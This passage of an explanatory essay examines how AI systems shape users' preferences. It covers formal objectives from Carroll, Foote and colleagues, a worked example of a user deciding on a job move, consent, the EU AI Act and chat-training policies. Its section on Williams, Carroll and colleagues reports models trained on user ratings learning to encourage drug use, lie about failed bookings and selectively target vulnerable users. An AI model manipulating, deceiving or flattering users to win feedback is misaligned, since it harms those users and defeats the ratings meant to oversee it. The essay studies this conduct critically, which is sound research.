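| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

With three or more steps, the best policy is to turn Bob into a believer.

Bob's much higher scores as a believer mean the AI is doing him a favour only if a point from one Bob is worth the same as a point from the other. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use another invented person to show how badly that assumption can go wrong. At first she scores inaction 5 and influence 0, and once influenced she scores them 25 and 20. She prefers inaction either way. But over ten steps inaction earns 50 points, while influencing her nine times and then stopping earns 185, because her influenced self gives both options higher scores. Bob couldn't protect himself by exaggerating his −100, because the believer could exaggerate too.

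### Why a shorter horizon is no cure

The horizon is the number of steps that count towards the total. The paper's Theorem 1 shows that Bob's example is part of a wider pattern. The theorem covers cases without chance events in which a person has two possible θs and can't return to the original one after leaving it, so it doesn't strictly apply to Bob, who can return. If the person's long-run average score per step is higher after influence than it could be without it, then every policy that maximises the sum of her real-time scores influences her, provided the horizon is long enough.

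This happens because influencing someone loses a fixed number of points once, while the gain recurs at every step. If the influence loses 1,000 points and then gains one point per step, the gains make up for the loss after about 1,000 steps. If she hates the idea of being influenced, that only delays when influencing her produces a net gain.

A shorter horizon can help because some kinds of influence take more steps than a short-sighted system can plan, and others don't bring enough reward within the horizon to make up for what the system gives up at first. But a short horizon can also leave out the harm that influence does later. Clickbait gets a click now and makes people trust the site less, so a system that counts only the next click will keep choosing it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. A longer horizon could, however, let a system learn how to make people addicted.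 In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is worthwhile for the system with a horizon of 6 to 15 steps but not with a shorter or longer one.

Developers may also be using a longer horizon than they think. A video site might choose one video at a time, picking whichever it expects will keep the user watching longest in that session. If the site keeps retraining its predictions on data from its latest recommender, under favourable conditions it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans the whole session.

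### Eight objectives

No choice of horizon removes every incentive to influence people, so Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare objectives that differ in whose scores count. In the table below, R(t; θ) is the score that a person with parameter θ gives step t. Her parameter is θ(0) at the start, θ(t) at step t and θ(H) at the end. Σ means the sum over all steps.

The last two columns show what the AI would do with Bob, who starts as his usual self, and with Derek, a character adapted from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he doesn't pursue it. If the AI motivated him to, he would hate being a poet.

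| Objective | What the AI maximises | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(t; θ(t)) | Makes him a believer | Leaves him alone |
| Final | Σ R(t; θ(H)) | Makes him a believer | Makes him a poet |
| Initial | Σ R(t; θ(0)) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(t; θ), averaged over the θs he might have had at step t without the AI | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
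| Constrained real-time | Σ R(t; θ(t)), but only with policies that let θ develop as it would without the AI | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic | R(t; θ(t)) for the current step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Privileged | Σ R(t; θ*), where the designers choose θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No single sum: the policy must be at least as good as doing nothing for every θ he could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

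The argument for the real-time objective is that whoever lives through a moment should be the one to judge it. The example of Bob shows the problem with this objective.

The final objective relies on hindsight, since people often judge their choices better afterwards. But it lets the AI do anything the person ends up approving of. Even over one step, it rewards converting Bob more than leaving him alone, because a converted Bob scores his conversion 100, while an unconverted Bob scores being left alone 10.

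The initial objective can give the AI a reason to change θ, even though later changes in θ don't affect the scoring. Satisfying Derek's original ambition, for example, makes him someone who no longer has it. The initial objective can also lock people into the preferences they started with. If Bob is already a believer when the AI meets him, it will keep him one, and bring him back if he starts to doubt. A therapy chatbot trained on what a patient wanted on the first day could likewise keep encouraging thoughts he would otherwise have come to question.

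The natural-shifts objective, which Carroll and colleagues used in their recommender study, avoids some of this by letting people's standards develop as they would have without the AI. But it doesn't reward the AI for helping people develop further than that, and it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition without the AI.

The constrained real-time objective rules out all influence, which leaves the AI with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is partly to change how people think.

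A myopic system can still influence people if the influence is rewarded immediately, as with clickbait. It is also less capable because it can't plan ahead.

The privileged objective works well if the designers choose the right θ*. They could choose what Gabriel calls informed preferences, or what Eliezer Yudkowsky named coherent extrapolated volition in 2004. The latter is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Nobody can observe such preferences directly, so someone has to judge what they are.

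Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that a general formula may be unable to make this judgement. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Her numbers are identical to Bob's, yet many people would side with the usual Bob and with the energised Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers has to treat the two cases alike. Designers could add the information that exercise is good for people and conspiracy theories are not, but they would then be making the judgement themselves.

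### Influence that every version of a person accepts

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, short for Pareto-unambiguous desirability. It has two conditions:

1. For every θ the person could come to have, her expected total score under the policy is at least as high as it would be if the AI did nothing.
2. No other policy that meets the first condition is better for one θ and at least as good for all the others.

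This permits influence if every version of the person accepts it. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all think staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the AI may encourage either career.

Philosophers have debated similar tests for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person thinks afterwards that it made her better off. Richard Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge could produce that opinion, and suggested requiring her approval both before and after. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to a series of actions.

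Its weakness is that different versions of a person often disagree, and then doing nothing may be the only policy that passes. The paper suggests that developers should then ask whether to build the system at all.

### Which objectives current training resembles

Carroll, Foote and colleagues think that recommender systems trained with reinforcement learning come closest to the real-time objective, because they add up clicks and other engagement as it happens. Most recommenders in use in 2024 optimized only for immediate engagement, which is closer to the myopic objective.

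Which objective RLHF resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each word or part of a word is a step, RLHF resembles the final objective, because the annotator judges the answer only after reading all of it. An answer can then score well by winning the annotator over with flattery or an air of authority. The authors admit that this stretches the idea of preference change to include any shift in the annotator's opinion while reading. If each whole reply is a step, standard RLHF is closer to the myopic objective, because it trains the model to do well on the next reply alone.

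The objective also depends on when people give feedback. If a company trained on the thumbs-up Maya gave at the end of her chat, as a rating of the whole conversation, it would be close to using the final objective. If it instead asked her to rate every reply and maximised the total rating, it would be close to using the real-time objective.

These comparisons assume that the system can identify which θ produced each rating. In practice, reward models combine ratings from many people with different views and moods. Lambert notes that an annotator's preferences can also shift during a long run of comparisons, although training treats each comparison as independent. The resulting reward model resembles a privileged objective, but nobody chose its θ*.

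Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on users' ratings leads to harmful influence. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained small open models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Within a few rounds, a model that had mostly behaved well was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal to go ahead. It also told users that failed bookings had succeeded. In the scenario most like Maya's, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and far more of these users did it.

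Even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and encourage them, while behaving well with everyone else. Filtering out harmful conversations before training helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, it stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Other AI models played the users, so these results show what training can reward but not how often real assistants influence people this way. The researchers also set up the smoking scenario so that users who took the harmful step enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly, which they admit is unrealistic. Most of the influence appeared with horizons of one or two steps, which supports the paper's warning about short horizons. Exploratory runs with up to ten steps didn't produce significantly more influence,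 but the training was unstable, so Theorem 1 remains untested in language models.

### Maya's scores

Suppose Maya does have a slight preference before she asks about the job, and the assistant can persuade her to move. The numbers are invented.

| | Score for staying | Score for moving |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 6 | 5 |
| After the chat | 4 | 9 |

If the assistant does nothing, Maya keeps her first scores and stays. If it argues for the new job, she ends up with the second set and moves.

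Under the initial objective, only her first scores count. Staying beats moving by 6 to 5, so the assistant leaves her alone.

Under the final objective, she judges the outcome by the scores she ends up with. She gives staying a 6 if the assistant leaves her alone and moving a 9 if it persuades her, so the assistant should persuade her. If another conversation could make her so fond of her current city that she gave staying a 10, the assistant should have that conversation instead.

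ParetoUD forbids the persuasion. The later Maya gains five points from it (9 instead of 4), but the earlier Maya loses one (5 instead of 6), and any loss rules it out. If the earlier Maya had also given moving a 6, ParetoUD would require the assistant to persuade her, since the later Maya would gain and the earlier Maya would lose nothing.

So a one-point difference in Maya's scores determines whether ParetoUD forbids or requires persuading her. Some people's ratings in the PRISM data varied by more than one point for no clear reason. An assistant that followed ParetoUD could therefore treat Maya differently depending on which evening it asked for her scores.

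ParetoUD also counts versions of Maya that nobody intends to create. If another conversation could have left her scoring staying 9 and moving 4, that version of her would be worse off moving, so ParetoUD would forbid the move even if the other two versions accepted it. ParetoUD therefore allows an assistant to do less as it gets better at persuading people in either direction.

The reason for the change matters too, as it did for the shifting kidney choices that Keswani and colleagues recorded. If Maya's scores changed because the assistant corrected a mistake about rents, there is a good case for using the later ones. Carroll, Foote and colleagues agree that it would be strange to treat a corrected belief as a change in what someone wants. But θ combines beliefs, moods and preferences, so separating these cases in the model requires further assumptions.

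### If Maya had no ranking before the chat

In the original example, Maya had no settled view, so there were no scores of 6 and 5 for the initial objective to use. The final objective still works, but only with scores that the chat produced. ParetoUD can no longer count an objection from the earlier Maya, only from the versions of her that a conversation could create. If one version would prefer to stay and another to move, the first blocks any persuasion to move. The second can't block staying, because if the assistant does nothing, the offer lapses at the end of the week and Maya stays. ParetoUD therefore favours the status quo, although Maya never preferred it.

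Giving both options a score of 5 would not fix this, because equal scores would mean Maya is indifferent. An extra £100 a year would then be enough to make her choose the job, but it probably wouldn't be enough if she hasn't worked out how to weigh her friends against her career.

The model can hide this gap because it defines a person's scores as whatever the best available method would learn about how she currently evaluates things. If an assistant asks Maya for two numbers, she will probably give them. Slovic's findings suggest that her answers would depend on how it asked, so her "initial" preference would itself come out of a conversation with an AI. The paper defines scores this way because its authors doubt that anyone could access a person's one true reward function, or even that one exists. The definition works well enough for Bob, who has firm views both before and after, but it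 can't distinguish a preference that changed from one that didn't exist.

### Allowing several rankings at once

One reply is to let the model represent Maya's uncertainty instead of forcing her preferences into a single ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, meaning that for some pairs of options they neither prefer one nor find the two equally good. The researchers conclude that a single utility function can only approximate what such people want.

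The usual training data doesn't record when people find two answers incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticises developers for generally making people choose between two answers without letting them say so. It proposes giving each option several scores instead of one. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of someone who chooses Lisbon over Barcelona. Her choice alone doesn't show whether she prefers Lisbon or had to pick a city and thought neither was better.

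Maya could then have two rankings, one for each way of weighing her friends and her career. Suppose she also has an offer for a dull job in a third city.

| | Staying | Moving for the better job | Moving for the dull job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friends matter more | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Career matters more | 4 | 9 | 3 |

This is an improvement, because the assistant can now rule out the dull job, which is the worst option on both rankings. But the rankings differ on the other two options, so the advice depends on which rule the developers choose. If the assistant may recommend anything that isn't worse than another option on every ranking, it may steer Maya toward either one. If it may only recommend what is at least as good as staying on every ranking, it can't recommend the better job. If it averages the rankings, the two options tie at 6.5.

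Adding probabilities helps in some cases. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) allows a person's preferences to be a distribution over rankings. Suppose the model assigns a 70% probability to Maya putting her career first. If she already has a ranking and the assistant doesn't know it, that probability is a good reason to lean towards the job. But if it means that 70% of the conversations she might have would lead her to put her career first, the assistant can change the probability by choosing the conversation.

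An assistant could also show Maya both rankings and let her weigh them. She might want this, but the model has difficulty representing that wish because its scoring rule covers actions and their results in the world, but not the change from one θ to another. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people score such changes directly. Maya could then object to being talked into something even if she would be happy with the result.

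### What would have happened without AI

Three of the eight objectives (natural shifts, constrained real-time and ParetoUD) depend on what would happen if the AI did nothing, and so does the paper's definition of influence. These are also the objectives that do most to limit influence. In Maya's case, "without AI" could mean at least three things:

- This assistant declines to answer her question.
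- Maya has never used an AI assistant.
- Nobody has.

The first baseline is the easiest to measure, since a company could withhold advice from a random group of users. But if Maya's assistant declines to advise her, she may open a competitor's app and get the same advice. By this baseline, her assistant had almost no influence on her, even though an AI formed her preference. A refusal may also influence her, for instance if she takes it as a sign that the decision is riskier than she thought.

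The second baseline is hard to observe now that so many people use AI. It also doesn't remove AI from Maya's life, because her sister may have asked an assistant what to tell her. To use the third baseline, researchers would have to guess how a whole society would have developed.

Social media researchers have a similar problem. To measure how much a recommender amplifies some posts, they have compared it with newest-first feeds, random recommendations, other recommenders and no platform at all, and they still disagree about which comparison is best. Carroll, Foote and colleagues admit that the baseline is difficult to define in practice. They say developers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially difficult to define.

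The baseline also moves over time, so a rule meant to prevent influence can protect the results of earlier influence. Suppose that ten years of AI advice have led people to put their careers first, and that they would continue to do so without further advice. The constrained real-time objective would then forbid a new assistant from changing their minds, even if most of them would have put their friends first had AI never existed.

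### Later versions of the model

Some later work in effect adopts one of the eight objectives. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests how well AI models keep up with simulated users whose preferences change over many conversations. It scores answers by what the user wants now, as under the real-time objective, regardless of how she came to want it. This is sensible if a user used to like bullet points and now prefers paragraphs. But by the same standard, an assistant that had just talked Maya into moving would be right to treat the move as what she wants.

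*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) studies whole populations instead of single users. It examines how the strength of alignment interacts with changes in the environment, people's social connections and the differences between them.

Kanwal and Tran extend the model. They think ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, and that influence is natural and unavoidable, so designers should govern it instead of trying to eliminate it. They separate a person's beliefs from her preferences, so the model could treat correcting her belief about rents differently from changing what she wants. They also split preferences into layers, from passing wants and practical goals to identity and values. Finally, they distinguish what the AI does from how designers have it present information and ask questions.

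In their version, the AI tries to improve its estimate of the person's well-being over time, but only within limits on how it may change her. A coherence limit caps how much the layers of her preferences may conflict with one another. A reflective endorsement limit requires that she not be too dissatisfied with what happened when she looks back at the end. A third limit caps how far the AI may shift her preferences compared with a baseline policy.

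Kanwal and Tran call this a sketch, and someone would still have to choose numbers for the limits. Maya's case suggests that the model would depend mainly on the limit on influence. After the persuasive chat, she scores moving 9 and staying 4, so she would look back on the move with approval. The assistant could also have made her preferences more coherent by convincing her that her friends matter less than she thought. Only the limit on how far it may shift her preferences could rule this out, and applying that limit requires a baseline, even though she had no settled preference before she asked.

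## Consent to being influenced and to the use of the resulting data

A company that can't work out what Maya would have wanted without AI could ask for her permission instead. If she freely let the assistant influence her, what she would have wanted otherwise may matter less. But agreeing to get advice is different from agreeing to let it change what she wants, or to let a company train on the result. Maya seems to have given permission by starting the conversation and choosing to rate it, but she may not have agreed to all three.

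| What Maya could agree to | What she did | What she can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Getting advice | Asked whether she should go | She can close the chat or ignore the answer |
| Letting the advice change what she wants | Nothing, because nobody asked her | Little, since she may no longer see a reason to |
| Letting the company train on the chat and the rating | Accepted the terms and pressed a button | She can stop future use, but a trained model keeps what it learned |

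Asking for advice implies some openness to influence. Maya asked whether she should go, so she can hardly complain that the answer affected her decision. But she didn't ask to care less about her friends. The AI told her what to prioritise as well as whether to go, and we can't tell from her question whether she wanted that. People often don't realise how much of their judgement they leave to AI, as Cheng and colleagues' data donors showed. Sharma and colleagues warn that deferring to an AI can harm people, especially when they haven't given informed consent.

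A person can also want to be changed without wanting to supply training data. Someone who asks an assistant to help her stop wanting cigarettes agrees to have her preferences changed, but she may not want a company to keep a record of her relapses.

### Agreeing beforehand

People normally consent to something before it happens, with a fair idea of what it will be, but for some choices they may be unable to get that idea. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. The standard way to choose rationally is to estimate how good and how likely each outcome is. But having a child is so unlike anything else that a person can't estimate how good it would be for her, just as she can't know the taste of Vegemite before trying it. A cautious rule such as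 "avoid the worst outcome" doesn't help, because she would still need to know how bad each outcome is. Parenthood also often replaces a person's core preferences, so she will judge the result by standards she doesn't yet have. Paul calls experiences that both teach and change people in this way transformative.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes several objections. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to raise a much younger sibling has at least some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience that nobody can describe, and it seems rational to look. Paul replies that a person who relies on other people's reports isn't choosing by what the experience would be like for her, so the choice isn't authentically her own.

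Moving to another city is a milder case than having a child. Maya has lived in a city, had jobs and missed friends, so she can guess much of what the move would be like, but it could still change what she values. According to Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggests that people who emigrate come to share more of their new society's values. A move within one country would presumably change her less.

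The chat raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale, because Maya can't know beforehand which ranking she will end up with. That alone doesn't make consent impossible. A post on a BMJ medical ethics blog points out that the law accepts consent to organ donation and high-risk surgery despite deep uncertainty about how these will affect a person. Patients can agree to a procedure and its risks without knowing the outcome, but they do know they are having an operation. Maya would need to know at least that she might leave the chat with new priorities, and that another assistant might have given her different ones.

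Maya would also need some basis for agreeing to be influenced. In *Transformative Decisions and Their Discontents*, McCoy and Ullman (2019) ask whether people facing transformative decisions have any preferences to decide by. Maya might have no preference between friends and career but still be sure how she wants to decide. For instance, she might want to hear both sides and talk to her sister before hearing a verdict. She could consent to influence on those terms.

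### Small steps

In *Opting*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1985) describes a kind of big decision with four features. It transforms a person's beliefs and desires, she can't undo it, she knows both of these things, and she goes on judging her life against the option she rejected. The person has to choose by her present beliefs and desires, although the choice will replace them with others she can't foresee. Ullmann-Margalit suggests breaking the decision into reversible steps where possible. Someone offered an academic post in a country she has never visited could first teach there for a term, then bring her family for a year, and only then decide.

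Maya has a week, but she could ask the firm for a trial period. An assistant could also take small steps, by stopping before it gives its conclusion and asking whether she wants to hear it.

But people can also change through small steps without agreeing to the change. Ullmann-Margalit calls this drifting, where a person makes a series of decisions that each look minor and only later sees that together they determined her life. She cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who noted that people can get locked into a career or a marriage this way without making a definite decision. *Expanding Transformative Experience* (2019) likewise argues that many transformative experiences build up gradually. Someone who asks an assistant about her job every week for a year may never send a message that seems important enough to require consent, so reversible steps protect her only if she at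 some point reviews them together.

Agreements made in advance can also bind people too tightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune. Fearing that wealth will change him, he tells his wife that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. A user could give her assistant similar instructions, such as never to let her talk herself out of her principles. If she changed her mind ten years later for good reasons, the assistant would have to choose between her earlier instruction and her current request. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with dementia wants something she refused in writing while she was well.

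### Approving afterwards

If Maya can't know beforehand what she will come to want, she could say afterwards whether she approves. *Transforming Others* (Howard, 2015) examines the reasoning "you'll be glad I did it", mainly as parents use it. Its starkest example is an old clown from the Fratellini family, who said on French television that his father had broken his legs in childhood to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. The father could have predicted his son's approval, but that clearly didn't entitle him to break a child's legs.

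Howard thinks the mistake is to consider only one future. The father asked whether his son would be glad if he broke his legs, but not how his son would feel if he didn't. She finds the same problem in a harder case, where a hearing mother decides whether her deaf baby should have cochlear implants. He may well grow up to be glad of her decision whether or not he gets them, so neither prediction can settle the matter. Howard thinks future attitudes can help justify a decision, but only when people compare them across all the relevant futures.

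A company could run this comparison for advice. Suppose it randomly advised some people in Maya's position to move and others to stay, and a year later 90% of both groups were glad of the advice. The company would learn little about which recommendation was better. If 90% of one group and 40% of the other were glad, it would learn more, though perhaps only that people adapt to one city more easily than to the other.

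Jon Elster discusses that possibility in *Sour Grapes*. In the fable of the title, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If all that matters is satisfying wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them. He also points out that if people's preferences adapted without limit, anything done to them would satisfy them, so their satisfaction could not guide anyone's choice. For an AI developer, the equivalent is an assistant so persuasive that users approve of whatever it recommends.

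Approval afterwards has some value as evidence because people's preferences adapt only to a limited extent. Some of Claude's users regretted sending messages it had written for them. Their regret is more informative than other users' approval because they objected even after Claude had the opportunity to influence their preferences.

A person who sincerely and lastingly approves of how their preferences have changed may still be the wrong judge of the change. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of her essay, Ullmann-Margalit mentions a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had become boring after having theirs. He eventually had a child, became boring in the way he had feared, and was happy. His earlier self had objected to acquiring the preferences that his later self approved of having. Ullmann-Margalit asks, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"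 but doesn't say which self was right.

### Counting earlier and later selves together

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew combines the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he treats a person as a series of selves with their own values, gives each self a weight, and recommends the option with the highest weighted total. One version of Maya scores staying 6 and moving 5 before the chat, and would score moving 9 if the assistant persuaded her. If she stays, both selves score the outcome 6. If she moves, the earlier self scores it 5 and the later self 9, which averages 7 with equal weights, so she should move. Staying has the higher total only if the earlier self has more than three quarters of the weight.

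Paul objects that this treats a person's future selves like other people. She also doubts that anyone can compare scores between selves and say, for example, that a 9 from the later Maya means more satisfaction than a 6 from the earlier one. A further problem is that the more enthusiastic an assistant can make the later Maya, the less the earlier one's objection counts. If it could get her to score moving 20, then under this approach she should move unless the earlier self had more than about 93% of the weight.

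Pettigrew also applies this approach to nudges that change a person's values, where his weighting at least counts her earlier values. But the approach is a theory of what a person should choose, and an assistant could do the whole calculation without asking her. Pettigrew (2021) says in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that philosophers have discussed at length what changing preferences mean for rational choice, but have hardly considered what they mean for autonomy.

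### A fair process

A process-based standard judges consent by how the assistant influenced Maya rather than by which version of her agreed. At a minimum, she should be able to see what the assistant recommends and why, and be free to disagree or put off deciding. She should also hear the case for alternatives, including staying, and have other people to ask.

Elster's example of the fox shows why openness matters. A Buddhist who works at giving up a desire and a fox that decides the grapes are sour both end up not wanting something, but only the Buddhist is aware that he is changing what he wants.

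Giving reasons openly may not be enough to make influence acceptable. Farbod Akhlaghi, in *Transformative Experience and the Right to Revelatory Autonomy*, argues that people have a moral right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they would become. In one of his examples, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid city job to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend considers trying to stop him. Akhlaghi thinks that even rational argument can violate this right if it comes too forcefully or before the person has had a chance to think, or if the adviser argues as if he knew what the choice would be like for someone else. He allows others to override the right for serious reasons, such as stopping a would-be killer.

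By these standards, the assistant advised Maya too early, because it reached a conclusion after two questions, when she had barely begun to think. If it told her that she would soon make friends in the new city, it also claimed knowledge it didn't have.

Duarte d'Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, reject a special right of this kind. They argue that it would leave out many transformative choices and cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. But they agree with Akhlaghi that interfering in transformative choices, including by argument, is justified much less often than people assume.

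Maya's case differs from Siavash's because she asked. According to his college, Christ's College, Cambridge, Akhlaghi grants that some requested advice, such as factual information, can be permissible. A recommendation goes further than facts, but Maya requested one, and refusing to let her ask for an opinion would be an odd way to protect her freedom to decide. But she asked what the assistant thought, and that request doesn't cover playing down whatever might make her hesitate.

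A fair process is the most useful of the three standards for consent, because an assistant can follow it during the chat and an outsider can check whether it did. It doesn't determine which choice Maya should make, but that is less of a weakness in a standard for consent than in an alignment target, because consent protects her authority over the decision rather than a particular result.

It is harder to check that people can resist the influence. Warnings made no difference in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing experiments, so a developer would have to measure how much people shift when the assistant favors one side or the other, as Choi and colleagues did with pensions.

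### Advice from friends, doctors and teachers

Friends, doctors and teachers also change what people want, usually without asking permission. Many universities describe transforming their students as part of their purpose, but students don't formally agree to acquire new values, and no applicant can fully understand at eighteen what she will care about at twenty-two.

They do often have a rough idea of the direction. The philosopher Agnes Callard, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia also describes, uses the example of someone who wants to learn to appreciate wine. She doesn't yet know what she should be tasting, but she is working towards a value she dimly grasps. This is a reasonable model of consent to being changed. A user who asks an assistant to help her become more patient has consented in this sense, but Maya hasn't, because she asked only about a job.

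People also have some protection when other people influence them. Maya knows that her sister would miss her, so she can discount her sister's advice to stay. Doctors have professional duties and must explain a treatment's risks. Students hear from many teachers who disagree with one another. Maya can't easily tell which way an assistant leans, and the same lean may affect millions of others who ask it similar questions.

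The comparison doesn't always favour people. An assistant won't be hurt if Maya ignores it, and it doesn't want her to stay nearby. A sister can be far more manipulative than a chatbot. So the comparison is a poor argument for requiring special consent every time an AI gives advice. It better supports designing assistants to give Maya what she gets from knowing her sister, especially some idea of the adviser's bias.

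### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans selling, providing or using an AI system that manipulates people in a harmful way, but only when all the conditions in Article 5(1)(a) are met.

| Condition | Does the advice to Maya meet it? |
|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Probably not, if it openly gave honest reasons |
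| The aim or the effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Probably not, if what it told her was accurate |
| As a result, the person makes a decision that she would not have made otherwise | Possibly, but nobody can tell |
| This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to | Unlikely, since she can leave the job |

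The condition about her decision resembles the definition of an AI-influenced preference. Both depend on what would have happened without the influence, which is hard to establish. The law's other conditions exclude most of the influence that matters in Maya's case. The law concerns decisions and harm, so an assistant that changed what a person cares about without deceiving or harming her would not break it.

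The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret the ban. The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. It also considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, even though quitting is unpleasant. The chatbot would therefore fall outside the ban, although it influences its users in a way they can't perceive.

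A company can't avoid the ban just by showing that it meant well, because the effect on behaviour is enough. According to the guidelines, a system may learn manipulative techniques in training, including by gaming human feedback, without anyone planning it. Models that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings learned to encourage drug use, which is close to what the ban describes. A company that had released such a model might still argue that the model's techniques were not "purposefully" manipulative.

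Consent has only a small role in the Act. According to its preamble, the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy with the patient's explicit consent. The article itself doesn't let a company manipulate people just because they accepted its terms.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. Since 2 August 2025, authorities have been able to impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Enforcement started slowly because many member states missed the deadline, also 2 August, for naming the authorities responsible.

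### What users accept when companies train on their chats

Permission to train on a chat usually comes from a company's terms and settings. These were the main rules for personal accounts at the end of 2025:

| Company | Setting for training on chats | How to refuse | What happens to ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Users choose, but the notice to existing users had the switch already on | Turn the switch off | Anthropic stores the rated conversation and may train on it |
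| OpenAI | On by default | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone", or use a temporary chat | OpenAI may train on the whole rated conversation, even if the user has opted out |
| Google | On by default for adults | Turn off the activity setting, or use a temporary chat | Google receives the feedback with the related conversation, and human reviewers may read it |

Before Anthropic changed its policy in August 2025, it trained on consumer chats only if users opted in, gave feedback or triggered a safety review. It now keeps chats for up to five years if users allow training and normally for 30 days if they don't. If Google's reviewers have seen a chat, the company can keep it for up to three years, even if the user deletes it from her account. None of the three companies trains on business customers' data by default.

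Leaving a switch on is weak evidence of agreement. Under European data protection law, consent requires a clear affirmative act, and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count. Companies can avoid this requirement by relying on another legal basis. According to its European privacy policy, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" when it trains its models, so users have a right to object but don't have to agree first. Maya may therefore never have legally consented to training, although the company may still use her chat.

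Suppose Maya had turned training off before she asked about the job. She could still hand over the whole conversation by pressing thumbs-up, including what she said about her friends and her boredom at work, though she may only have meant to say thank you.

### When the rating records an influenced preference

Suppose instead that Maya read and understood the terms and was happy for the company to train on her chat. The company would have permission to use her rating, but the rating would still be nearly circular and wouldn't be evidence of what she wanted beforehand.

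The assistant's influence may also affect whether users agree to share their data. One click both rates the answer and shares the conversation, and a user who has just become enthusiastic about a plan has more reason to click than one who is still unsure. A company that relies on ratings may collect too many conversations from users the assistant persuaded and too few from those who closed the chat to think. Asking "Was this helpful?" and "May we train on this conversation?" separately would make the permission clearer. Asking the second question again some weeks later would let users who had changed their minds refuse.

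Such a refusal would not change any model the company had already trained on the chat. Deleting the chat would stop the company from using it again, but it would not undo what a model had learned from it or bring back Maya's earlier uncertainty about the job.

Her permission also can't cover everyone the data affects. Her friends and sister appear in the chat without having agreed to anything. If the rating makes the next model slightly more likely to recommend the better-paid job, that model will influence other people with similar offers, who know nothing about Maya and may weigh their friendships differently.

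## Proposals for aligning AI when preferences form in conversation

If Maya's rating can't show what she wanted before the chat, developers could align the assistant to something other than her preferences, or limit how it may shape them. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several ways to do this. How much preferences need to be replaced as a target is disputed, because they still work well for much of what people ask AI to do.

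### Where preferences still work

Even critics of preference-based alignment accept that a single score represents some preferences reasonably well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the examples of buying groceries, planning a trip and doing maths homework, where people usually know how they weigh quality against cost or comfort against time. A badly learned score also does limited damage if the system only handles such tasks. These requests are common, and only a small share of Claude conversations ask for personal guidance. Kanwal and Tran likewise think that simple targets are good enough for systems whose influence is small and brief, and that requirements should grow with that influence.

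Informed preferences extend this defence to some harder cases. Maya doesn't know the rents in the other city and has avoided thinking about the offer. An assistant could treat her as someone with limited time and information, and estimate what she would come to want with more of both. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a partial solution. The assistant would still be aligned to preferences, and a company could test its estimates by giving people facts and time and seeing what they choose.

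This works for Maya only if she would reach the same conclusion however she went about reflecting. Suppose a thousand people in her position had the same facts and a month to think, but half read about the job first and half about the friends they would leave. If 70% of the first group and 40% of the second chose to move, the order would have determined the choice of at least three people in ten. Those people would have no single informed preference for an assistant to estimate, and an assistant that chose the order would determine whether they moved.

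### Norms for the role of an assistant
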